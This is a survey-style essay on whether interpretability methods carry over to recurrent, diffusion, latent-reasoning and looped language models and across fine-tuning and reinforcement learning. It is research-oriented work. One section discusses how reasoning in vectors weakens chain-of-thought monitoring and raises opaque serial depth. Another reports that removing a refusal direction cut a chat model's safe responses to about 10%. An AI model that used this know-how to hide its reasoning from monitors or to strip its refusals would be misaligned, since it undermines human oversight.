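Researchers can find which connections between layers matter for a task in any model whose layers add to a residual stream. ACDC tests the connections one at a time, while edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all their effects at once. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso modified edge attribution patching to score each token position separately. After they used both tools to prune a recurrent model, it still got 88% of new sentences right.

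This explains only part of the task. The researchers don't know what information moves between tokens before layer 39 or how later layers turn layer 39's output into a name. A sparse graph shows which connections matter, but researchers still have to work out what each one does.

### Assigning credit to the input

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) estimates how much each input word or pixel contributed to an output. It passes the output's score back through the network, dividing it up at each layer. The total should stay the same throughout, a requirement called conservation.

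Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, began with the simplest version, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output, and found that conservation broke at the gate, the activation function SiLU and the recurrent part. The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If $y = x \cdot x$, the gradient is $2x$, and multiplying by $x$ gives $2y$, so the relevance doubles. They fixed this by treating half of the product as a constant. SiLU multiplies $x$ by a number between 0 and 1, and they held that number constant. For the recurrent part, they held $A$, $B$ and $C$ constant at each step, although these depend on the current token.

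The researchers tested the method by hiding parts of images in order of relevance. They compared the damage from hiding the most relevant parts first with the damage from hiding the least relevant parts first. A larger gap means a more accurate explanation. The gap was 4.72 for MambaLRP, 2.68 for the best method based on hidden attention, and 2.55 for LRP without the new rules. The simplest version ran without errors, but its explanations were worthless, with a gap of −0.02, about the same as a random ranking.

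The rule for the recurrent part mattered most. The score fell to 0.14 without it but stayed above 4 when either of the other two rules was removed. However, the rule ignores a token's role in making the model store or forget something. Earlier work on transformers had made a similar compromise by treating attention's softmax as constant, so MambaLRP also shows know-how from transformers carrying over to recurrent models.

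### Whether the most active parts are the circuit

Researchers often locate a circuit by finding the units that respond most strongly to something. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested this shortcut on what they call the state sink. In Mamba, a setting called $\Delta$ controls how strongly each token overwrites the state. It is unusually high at boundaries such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker. Each channel has its own $\Delta$ in Mamba-1, while in Mamba-2 a group of channels, called a head, shares one.

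In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, Jiang and Zhang selected 254 heads whose $\Delta$ rose specifically at the start marker. Switching them off raised the loss on predicting line breaks by 6.8 nats more than switching off random heads did. (Each extra nat of loss divides the probability the model gives the right token by about 2.7.) They then selected 254 heads by overall strength of activation. Only 13 heads were in both sets, yet switching off the second set raised the loss by 7.3 nats. With the shared heads excluded, switching off the two sets raised it by 6.6 and 1.7 nats. Either set, tested alone, could have been mistaken for the only circuit that predicts line breaks.

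The heads also didn't seem to work through the signal used to identify them. Altering the input-dependent part of $\Delta$ changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. However, altering only that part left a learned baseline in $\Delta$ unchanged, so the intervention was milder than the one of the same name in Mamba-1.

Jiang and Zhang suspect that Mamba-2 spreads the work over overlapping sets of heads because many channels share one $\Delta$, which prevents any head from specializing in a single kind of boundary. In Mamba-1, the channels that responded to the start marker did carry the effect. Grouping Mamba-1's channels at random didn't reproduce Mamba-2's pattern, which suggests that coarse units alone aren't the cause. But the two models also differ in other ways, such as state size.

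The problem seems to come more from the method than from the architecture. The study compared two rival sets only in Mamba-2, so a second search might have found a rival set in Mamba-1 or the Pythia transformers too. One of the study's controls suggests this for Mamba-1. In both Mambas, switching off the start-marker units cut successful retrievals of a fact from a long text from 30 in 30 trials to none. Switching off different channels with similarly strong activations had the same result in Mamba-1 but did almost no harm in Mamba-2, so for retrieval, Mamba-1 had more than one set of essential units. Transformers also have backup components that take over when researchers remove the main one. Strong activation is therefore weak evidence of a unique circuit in any of these models, and a shared $\Delta$ may weaken it further.

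Jiang and Zhang recommend finding the units again by a different criterion, then switching off the units that only one of the two searches found. This check needs few resources and would work on any architecture.

### What each tool depends on

| What the tool needs | Tools | Result on recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| A residual stream that every layer adds to | Steering, probes, the tuned lens, SAEs | Worked with little or no change |
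| Activations that researchers can save and overwrite | Activation patching, automated circuit search | Worked, but researchers had to look inside layers and allow for shifted positions |
| A matrix that links a subject to its facts | Rank-one editing | Worked once researchers found a suitable matrix |
| Separate links between pairs of tokens | Attention maps, attention knockout | Needed hidden attention, and information still leaks through the convolution |
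| A rule for each operation in the network | Relevance propagation | Needed three new rules |
| A single set of units that does the job | Picking out the most active units | Unreliable, perhaps in transformers too |
| A state of fixed size | State steering, knockout by decay rate | New tools with no direct transformer counterpart |

Only the tool in the fourth row depends on anything like attention, and Mamba has a rough equivalent. Many more of the tools depend on the residual stream, including automated circuit search, which uses it to separate the contributions of different layers. A future architecture that kept attention but dropped residual connections would probably disable more of the tools than Mamba did.

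## Diffusion language models and models that reason without words

Most tools that worked on recurrent models needed a residual stream and little else. Diffusion language models and latent reasoning models both have one, because they still use transformer layers and change only the procedure around them. A diffusion model runs those layers over the same text many times, and a latent reasoning model passes on vectors instead of written words. So the tools should run on both, but it is less clear when to apply them and whether their output means the same thing as in an ordinary model.

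### Training SAEs on text with blanks

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and, for comparison, on two left-to-right models of matching size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. All the SAEs had about 16,000 features and were trained on the same text dataset, using residual stream activations from six depths.

In a left-to-right model, every activation comes from a position with a real token. A diffusion model reads text with many blanks, and the activation at a blank can only reflect a guess about the missing token. The team therefore trained separate SAEs on activations from blanks and from visible tokens.

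To test an SAE, researchers usually replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{with reconstruction}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}$$

This number is normally positive because the reconstruction loses information. In Dream's early layers, it was negative when the SAE could use only a few features at a time, meaning the model filled in blanks better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. LLaDA showed the same effect, while the left-to-right models showed it weakly or not at all.

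The cause is unknown, though early activations in a diffusion model may contain noise that a sparse reconstruction removes. The test is meant to check that the SAE copies the activations faithfully, but a copy that works better than the original must differ from it in some way that matters. For these layers, a low loss is therefore poor evidence of a faithful SAE, and researchers have to rely more on direct measures of reconstruction error, which the team also reported.

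Many of the features were recognizable. GPT-4o-mini wrote a one-line description of each feature, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. It was right every time for a feature that responds to the letters "ht", 93% of the time for one about the Internet of Things, and only 29% of the time for one it described as responding to the letter "e".

### Steering at every step

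A diffusion model recomputes every position at every step, so *DLM-Scope* adds the steering vector at every step too. For position $i$ at step $k$,

$$h_{i,k}' = h_{i,k} + \alpha\, m_f\, s_{i,k}\, v_f$$

where $v_f$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha$ the strength and $m_f$ a scaling factor. The switch $s_{i,k}$ is 1 for positions that get the vector and 0 for the rest. In Dream, the team steered all positions. In LLaDA, they steered only those still blank.

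They generated 30 tokens over 30 steps from neutral openings. Without steering, Dream continued "Once upon a time" with a tiny planet in a distant galaxy. When steered with a feature for audio equipment, it wrote about someone adjusting the sound. The overall score was $S = C + 0.3P$, where $C$ measures how far the text moved towards the concept and $P$ is the relative drop in perplexity, which is negative if the text became less fluent.

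| Layer | Qwen | Dream, SAE trained on visible tokens | Dream, SAE trained on blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Steering worked better on Dream than on Qwen at every depth except layer 14. The gap was by far the largest at layer 27, where steering Qwen hardly worked. LLaDA also outscored LLaMA at layer 26, 0.20 to 0.04. The team reports a typical advantage of two to ten times in deep layers, but at layer 23 Dream's best score was only about 1.6 times Qwen's.

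Some of this advantage may come from the larger number of interventions. Steering adds the vector to Qwen's activations once per position, but to Dream's 30 times. The additions don't accumulate directly, since each step starts again from the tokens, but the vector has 30 chances to change which tokens the model picks. The scores are good evidence that steering works in diffusion models, but weaker evidence that these models are inherently easier to steer.

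Repeated computation also affects reading features. In a left-to-right model, later text can't change the activations already computed at a position. In Dream, deep features kept changing even after the model had settled on a token. How much they changed depended on the order in which Dream filled the blanks. On school maths problems, filling them in random order gave 8% accuracy and fairly static features. Starting with the blanks where its predictions were most confident gave 56% to 59% accuracy, and features shifted a lot early on and then settled. A probe on a diffusion model could therefore give different readings for the same word at different steps.

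### When an attribute forms

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, found that steering equally at every step damages the text more than necessary. They trained SAEs on four diffusion models (Dream, LLaDA and the much smaller MDLM and SEDD) and tracked when the features for a text's topic, sentiment and style grew during generation.

The timing varied widely. In MDLM, topic features reached half of their growth 2% of the way through, while sentiment features reached that point at 23%. In Dream, none of the three attributes formed before the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model. Dream is also a weaker test of transfer for this reason, since it may have kept features that a diffusion model wouldn't learn if trained from scratch.

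Their remedy is to steer hardest while the attribute is forming. They divide generation into blocks, measure the share $f_b$ of the growth that falls in each block $b$, and multiply the steering strength by

$$w_b = \frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}$$

They also calculate how much this could help in an ideal case. Let $s_t$ be how far a unit of steering at step $t$ moves the attribute, and let $c_t$ reflect how much damage it does. For the same total damage, the best schedule shifts the attribute by $E^*$ and the uniform one by $E_{\text{unif}}$, where

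$$\frac{E^*}{E_{\text{unif}}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t c_t}\;\sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2/c_t}}{\sum_t s_t}$$

Suppose eight blocks have the same $c_t$ and steering works in only one of them. The ratio is then the square root of 8, so the best schedule moves the attribute about 2.8 times as far. If steering works equally well in all eight, the ratio is 1 and timing doesn't matter. Researchers can't observe $s_t$ and $c_t$ directly, so they use the growth of the SAE features as a proxy. The adaptive schedule balanced control and quality better than uniform steering across seven tasks on the four models.

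The method therefore transferred between diffusion models, but the findings about timing didn't. A schedule made for MDLM would apply most of its topic steering long before Dream's topic features begin to form.

Zhou and colleagues also compared features between models. Features from MDLM and SEDD, which have the same architecture and training data but different training losses, had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. The similarity was 0.23 for MDLM and Dream, which have different architectures and differ 56-fold in size but were trained with the same kind of loss. This suggests that the loss affects features more than the architecture does. But 0.23 is still low, and the study didn't include a retrained copy of any of its four models, which would have shown how similar features are between two runs of the same model.

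### Decoding vectors that replace written steps

CODI, a method closely related to Coconut, trains one model to reason both in words and in vectors, and makes the internal states of the two modes more similar. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each model could use six vectors before it answered.

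They first checked whether the models needed the vectors at all by cutting the latent reasoning short and forcing an answer. On two logic tasks, the answers almost never changed, even with no vectors. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

On one of these tasks, a puzzle called ProsQA, Coconut had seemed to consider several next steps at once. In this replication, Coconut on GPT-2 scored 98%, against 74% for written reasoning and 76% for no reasoning. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer in all three ways, so that every mode learned from the same data. Coconut then scored exactly the same with its vectors as without them. Its advantage had probably come from training on worked solutions, which the model without reasoning never saw.

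Arithmetic problems did require the vectors. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each vector and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. They then searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in each step. For Carmen's problem, they found the whole solution.

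They found a complete solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 got right, and for 65% to 71% of those that the other three models got right. When a model's answer was wrong, a correct solution turned up 24% to 36% of the time. As a check, they searched for solutions to unrelated problems of the same length, and even the best of five appeared only 2% to 8% of the time. The high figures therefore aren't just a result of searching through ten tokens per vector.

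However, these figures come from a search that could use numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. When the search could use only the vectors, the figure fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the other models. Most of these models' vectors seem to contain the results of steps, such as 30 and 40, but not the numbers that went into them, so a reader has to work out which calculation produced each result.

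This search works only if researchers already know a correct solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed another method for guessing which calculation a vector contains and testing the guess by changing the question. If a vector contains 10 × 3, changing three crosswords to four should change its top number from 30 to 40. They made three such changes for each step. For Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2, they could confirm a full chain of steps in 93% of cases if at least one of the three changes had to give the expected result, and in 67% if all three had to. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a failed decoding could be a sign that the answer is wrong. But the rate was also up to 49 points lower when Coconut ran on the larger Llama model.

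### Whether readable vectors do the reasoning

Two months later, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) argued that researchers can learn little from such evidence about how these models reason. Its main control was a model trained on Coconut's schedule but without vector feedback. In place of each vector, the model received a fixed "pause" token whose content it had learned in training. If latent feedback produces the reported patterns, this model shouldn't show them.

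On ProsQA, the control concentrated its predictions on the correct path step by step, much as Coconut did. On arithmetic, its pause positions contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's vectors did. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages showed the opposite pattern on ProsQA.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the vectors or pause tokens when the models answered:

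| Model, built on GPT-2 | Logic, with and without | Arithmetic, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed-up training stages | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |

The pause-token model shows most clearly that a vector's readability doesn't tell us how much the answer depends on it. It had more readable intermediate results than CODI, but removing them lowered its score by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI. The model in the second row even did arithmetic better without its vectors.

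Even vectors that a model can do without may affect its answers. Aswal and colleagues amplified the directions in each vector to which the loss was most sensitive. On the logic task, strongly amplifying these directions changed the answers of Coconut and the pause-token model much more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that vectors influence answers to varying degrees, and that researchers should measure a vector's influence before interpreting its contents.

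The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that the vectors hardly matter for logic but do matter for arithmetic, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their decoding evidence correlational. Changing the number of crosswords in the question from three to four shows that a vector's contents change with the question, but not that the model uses the vector to reach its answer. A more direct test would be to change the 30 in the vector to 20, leave the question alone, and see whether the answer falls from 70 to 60.

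In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) edited the vectors in models of up to eight billion parameters and concluded that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. Their evidence is mixed. Small edits aimed at the correct answer changed 22% to 24% of answers, so the vectors have some effect. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, while doing the same with written reasoning changed 95%. If the vectors contained the reasoning as fully as the written steps do, swapping them should have changed far more answers.

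Most of this evidence comes from models with about one billion parameters or fewer, which use six vectors and were trained on written solutions. Coconut's training replaced written steps with vectors, so it is unsurprising that some of the vectors can be translated into the numbers from those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, because that training does less to keep the vectors close to words.

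### Looped transformers

A looped transformer also reasons without words, but within a single token. It sends the residual stream through the same block of layers several times:

$$x^{(t)} = f\bigl(x^{(t-1)} + \tau_t\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the block and $\tau_t$ is a learned vector that marks the loop number. Four layers looped eight times do as much sequential computation as 32 ordinary layers, with an eighth of the parameters.

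*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studied small looped models on a task with known intermediate steps. Each prompt listed the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and asked where a walker would be after a given number of hops. The researchers put a linear probe after every layer to find when each node on the route became readable.

In the looped model, the nodes appeared one after another as the loops went on. In an ordinary 32-layer model that had also learned the task, no node beyond the start appeared for 25 layers. On a four-hop question, the rest of the route then became readable between layers 26 and 30. The looped model was therefore easier to follow on this task. Patching in states from a prompt with a different starting node also showed that the looped model uses these intermediate positions to reach its answer, which is the kind of causal evidence that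 Aswal and colleagues ask for.

Probes, the logit lens and activation patching all worked here with little change. But the model had only about three million parameters, and every step had a single correct value to look for. Sesodia and colleagues note that earlier researchers who used lenses on Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model, found little evidence that each loop carried out one step.

### Why written reasoning is the most exposed

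Companies often have a second AI model read what a model writes while it reasons and look for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend using this method alongside others, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. They ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile because it depends on the model writing its reasoning in human language. Probes, SAEs and steering need activations, which every model in this section has, so researchers can train a new probe if a new architecture changes them. But if the architecture moves the reasoning into vectors, a monitor has no text to read. Decoding the vectors could replace some of that text, but so far it yields only arithmetic steps in small models, and researchers still have to show that the model relies on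 the decoded steps.

Ordinary transformers write out long reasoning partly because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with more sequential steps than the layers can handle must go through written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a human can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, this depth grows with the number of layers. Coconut's six vectors multiply it by six or seven, because the model runs that many times without writing a word.

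The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, applied it to a diffusion model that Google DeepMind built from its Gemma 4 model. Between steps, DiffusionGemma passes on its current guesses as tokens, along with a vector for each position. If those vectors are unreadable, its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model. If they are readable, it is only 1.1 times. (The higher figure assumes 48 steps, and the model normally stops after 12 to 16.)

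Each of these vectors is an average of word embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. When the researchers kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, DiffusionGemma did just as well on coding, maths and science tests. It also maintained its performance when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, and most of the tokens they kept were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. A monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's.

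So a model's reasoning can stay readable even when the order of generation changes. But this result depends on the vectors being made from word embeddings, and Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to read. It is also harder to reconstruct how DiffusionGemma reaches an answer, because later parts of a text can influence earlier ones.

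In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping, and that this would make less of the model's thinking visible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. He also said that the computational depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra's loops add far less hidden computation than passing vectors from token to token could add over a long text.

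OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than before. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reviewed the evidence in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) and found none that looping is the cause. He thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less of its reasoning.

Other evidence suggests that written reasoning can become less informative without a radical change of architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and that some architectural changes add to this ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues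 (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

Developers can estimate in advance how an architecture will affect opaque serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the measure that requires only a model's design, training recipe and planned use. This version counts text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and nobody has since added new symbols or vectors to what the model can pass on. Among models with public weights, the depth has grown slowly, mostly in line with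 the number of layers. It could increase enormously in models that feed vectors forward through a whole text. But the measure by design excludes the effects of ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model's score could stay the same while its written reasoning became illegible.

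## What survives a change in training

Developers change how models learn more often than they change architectures. They first train a base model to predict text. Then they usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to get a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Many now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. None of these steps changes the architecture, so SAEs and steering vectors made for the base model will still run on the new one. Whether they are still accurate depends on how much the further training changed the model's internal representations.

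### From base model to chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, then replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction. The chat model's loss on ordinary text was 1.70 without any SAE, 1.78 with the chat SAE and 1.80 with the base SAE. Zeroing the activations raised it to 10.37. The base SAE accounted for 61% of the variation in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat SAE, but the lost detail hardly affected the predictions.

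These figures exclude activations with unusually large values, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start-of-text marker and line breaks. The base SAE reconstructed these badly. Training it on the chat model for another 5 million tokens fixed this, while training a new SAE took 800 million. Transfer failed altogether with an early Gemma model, whose weights had changed far more than usual during fine-tuning.

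In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer pairs of models at three depths. The share of variation that the base SAEs missed rose by about 5% when the base model read chats instead of web text, and by another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model, so the change of text had a larger effect than the fine-tuning. Diffusion models behave similarly. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues found that SAEs from the base version of Dream worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at layer 27, the deepest they tested.

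Good reconstruction is fairly weak evidence that researchers still understand the model, though. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and points out that some common SAE scores are about the same on models with randomized weights as on trained ones.

Galichin and colleagues' experiment on refusal is more informative. Using an SAE trained on base Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. When they combined the chat model's 64 features into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. When they did the same to the chat model using the base model's 64 features,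 the share fell only to about 70%.

The dictionary therefore survived fine-tuning, but knowledge of what the features do survived less well. Someone who had studied only the base model would have chosen mostly the wrong features to monitor. Researchers also label features by what makes them fire, so they should recheck the label of any feature that now fires on something else.

### Looking for what training added

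Fine-tuning takes much less computation than the original training, so it may be easier to find what it changed than to study the whole model again. This approach is called model diffing. One popular tool for it is the crosscoder, with its single dictionary for both models. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ but two directions, one per model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

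If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to zero, the feature does nothing to rebuild the base model's activations, and it is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning created it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this conclusion is often wrong. The problem is the penalty that keeps the number of active features low:

$$\sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

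The penalty increases with the length of every direction. If a concept is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the concept's base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Splitting doesn't increase the penalty, because the penalty adds the two lengths whether they belong to one feature or two.

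Minder and colleagues checked for features wrongly labeled chat-only by measuring how well each one could explain the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features had looked exclusive to the chat model, and most failed this check. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch, with no penalty on vector length, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only features included several for refusal, one for questions about the model's own experiences and one for false statements by the user. About 40% fired mainly on the special tokens that mark each speaker's turn.

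These features also affected predictions. The researchers added some of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The half ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few words of a reply, while the other half closed 6%.

A crosscoder still can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different places, because both models share the strength $f_j$. The refusal features that Galichin and colleagues traced back to the base model could easily look new in a crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes reserving part of the dictionary for each model, which guarantees that some features are exclusive to one model. But this might happen even when training has added no new concepts, so researchers still have to test what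 the reserved features do.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could plausibly change a model more than chat training does, since it rewards any output that succeeds instead of showing the model what to write. So far, researchers have found mostly small changes.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths and saved 13 versions during training. They fitted one SAE to all of them, so that each feature corresponded to the same direction throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers. The ones that grew stronger fired on things like arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step.

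Most of the measured improvement was also in format. The model gave the right answer inside the required tags on 5% of problems before training and 17.5% afterwards. Counting correct answers in any format, the score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features to the original model had about the same effect as the training. A longer run did improve the reasoning, with correct answers in any format rising from 30% to 41%. The SAE missed about half of the variation in the activations, so it could also have missed important changes.

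Tool use gives a similar result, with one feature having a large effect. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared a Qwen model before and after training to call software tools, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for the trained model. Amplifying one of these features made the model name the right tool 65 percentage points more often on 40 prompts. Because they amplified it in the model that already had the training, the result shows that the feature controls the skill, but not that it is all the base model was missing.

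Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models out of their base models. They studied nine pairs, as follows:

1. They trained a tiny SAE on the reasoning model's sentences, which sorted them into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result.
2. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards what the reasoning model would write next.
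3. They let the base model write the answer. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

They then measured how much of the improvement this hybrid recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

Recovery averaged about 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. It was only 11% for four models trained by distillation, which means imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. Three of the nine reasoning models share the same 32-billion-parameter base, which makes them the fairest comparison:

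| How the model learned to reason | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| Distillation | 32% | 15% |
| Distillation-style training, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. The hybrid needed steering on only 5–12% of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning, and adding a randomly chosen vector instead of the right one cut recovery to 20–28%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports their conclusion with a simpler test on competition maths. The base model recovered 90.5% of the improvement when the trained model's tokens were used at about 4% of positions and it wrote the rest itself.

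I would not read the 76% as the share of the model that stayed the same. Neither experiment removes the trained model, which still determines when to intervene. The 40% of the gain on harder maths that the hybrid missed could be something new. Low recovery after distillation could also just mean that the steering vectors weren't good enough, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

Even distillation seems to build on representations the base model already had. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model stops, writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran a distilled model's reasoning through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and made a steering vector from the base model's activations shortly before each backtrack. This vector made the distilled model backtrack more but had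 no such effect on the base model. The direction already existed in the base model, and training had apparently connected it to a new behaviour. The direction was a poor probe for backtracking because it was also active in many places where the model didn't backtrack.

Further training also often preserves a model's circuits while changing how the model uses them. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used edge attribution patching on four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters. Reinforcement learning generally strengthened the connections between components and spread the work over more of them, though not on every dataset and setting. DPO, a method that trains directly on people's preferences between answers, had weaker and less consistent effects. These averages don't show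 whether the same connections still matter, but *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites several studies of particular circuits, most of which found that training reused them. In one, fine-tuning strengthened a circuit for tracking objects. In another, DPO left an ability in place but trained the model to bypass it, so a researcher who found the old circuit intact could wrongly assume that the model still used it.

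### Learning that continues after release

Most language models stop learning before release, so researchers can study a fixed set of weights. A model that kept learning from its users would change after every safety test, and copies of it could become different from one another. There is hardly any direct evidence on how well interpretability would work on such a model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) offers a way to study this. It uses a crosscoder with a separate set of directions for each stage of training, which lets researchers follow a feature as the model learns one task after another.

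The saved versions in Du and colleagues' experiment are a rough substitute for a continually learning model. The set of active features moved smoothly away from the original and still overlapped with it by 72% at the end. This suggests that occasional SAE updates that take little compute might be enough, as they were for Mistral. But about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 of 600 steps, before the first version after the start was saved. Researchers who checked a continually learning model on a fixed schedule could miss most of a change while it was happening.

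### AI that learns from reward and planning

The models discussed so far were all first trained to predict text. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the most dangerous future systems may not be. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and learns from scratch during a person's life, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is largely innate and supplies rewards. A brain-like AI would similarly build a model of the world from experience, generate possible thoughts and plans, and keep the ones it expected to be rewarding. It would also continue learning while in use.

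Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would differ in kind from a language model. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, because a model learns to predict what a person would write next and then writes it. People don't work this way, since they can expect a friend to say something without wanting to say it themselves. On his view, language models get much of their humanlike behaviour from this imitation, while a brain-like AI would get its behaviour from its rewards and plans. Features for playing a helpful assistant, or for the turn markers in a chat, might then have no counterpart in such an AI.

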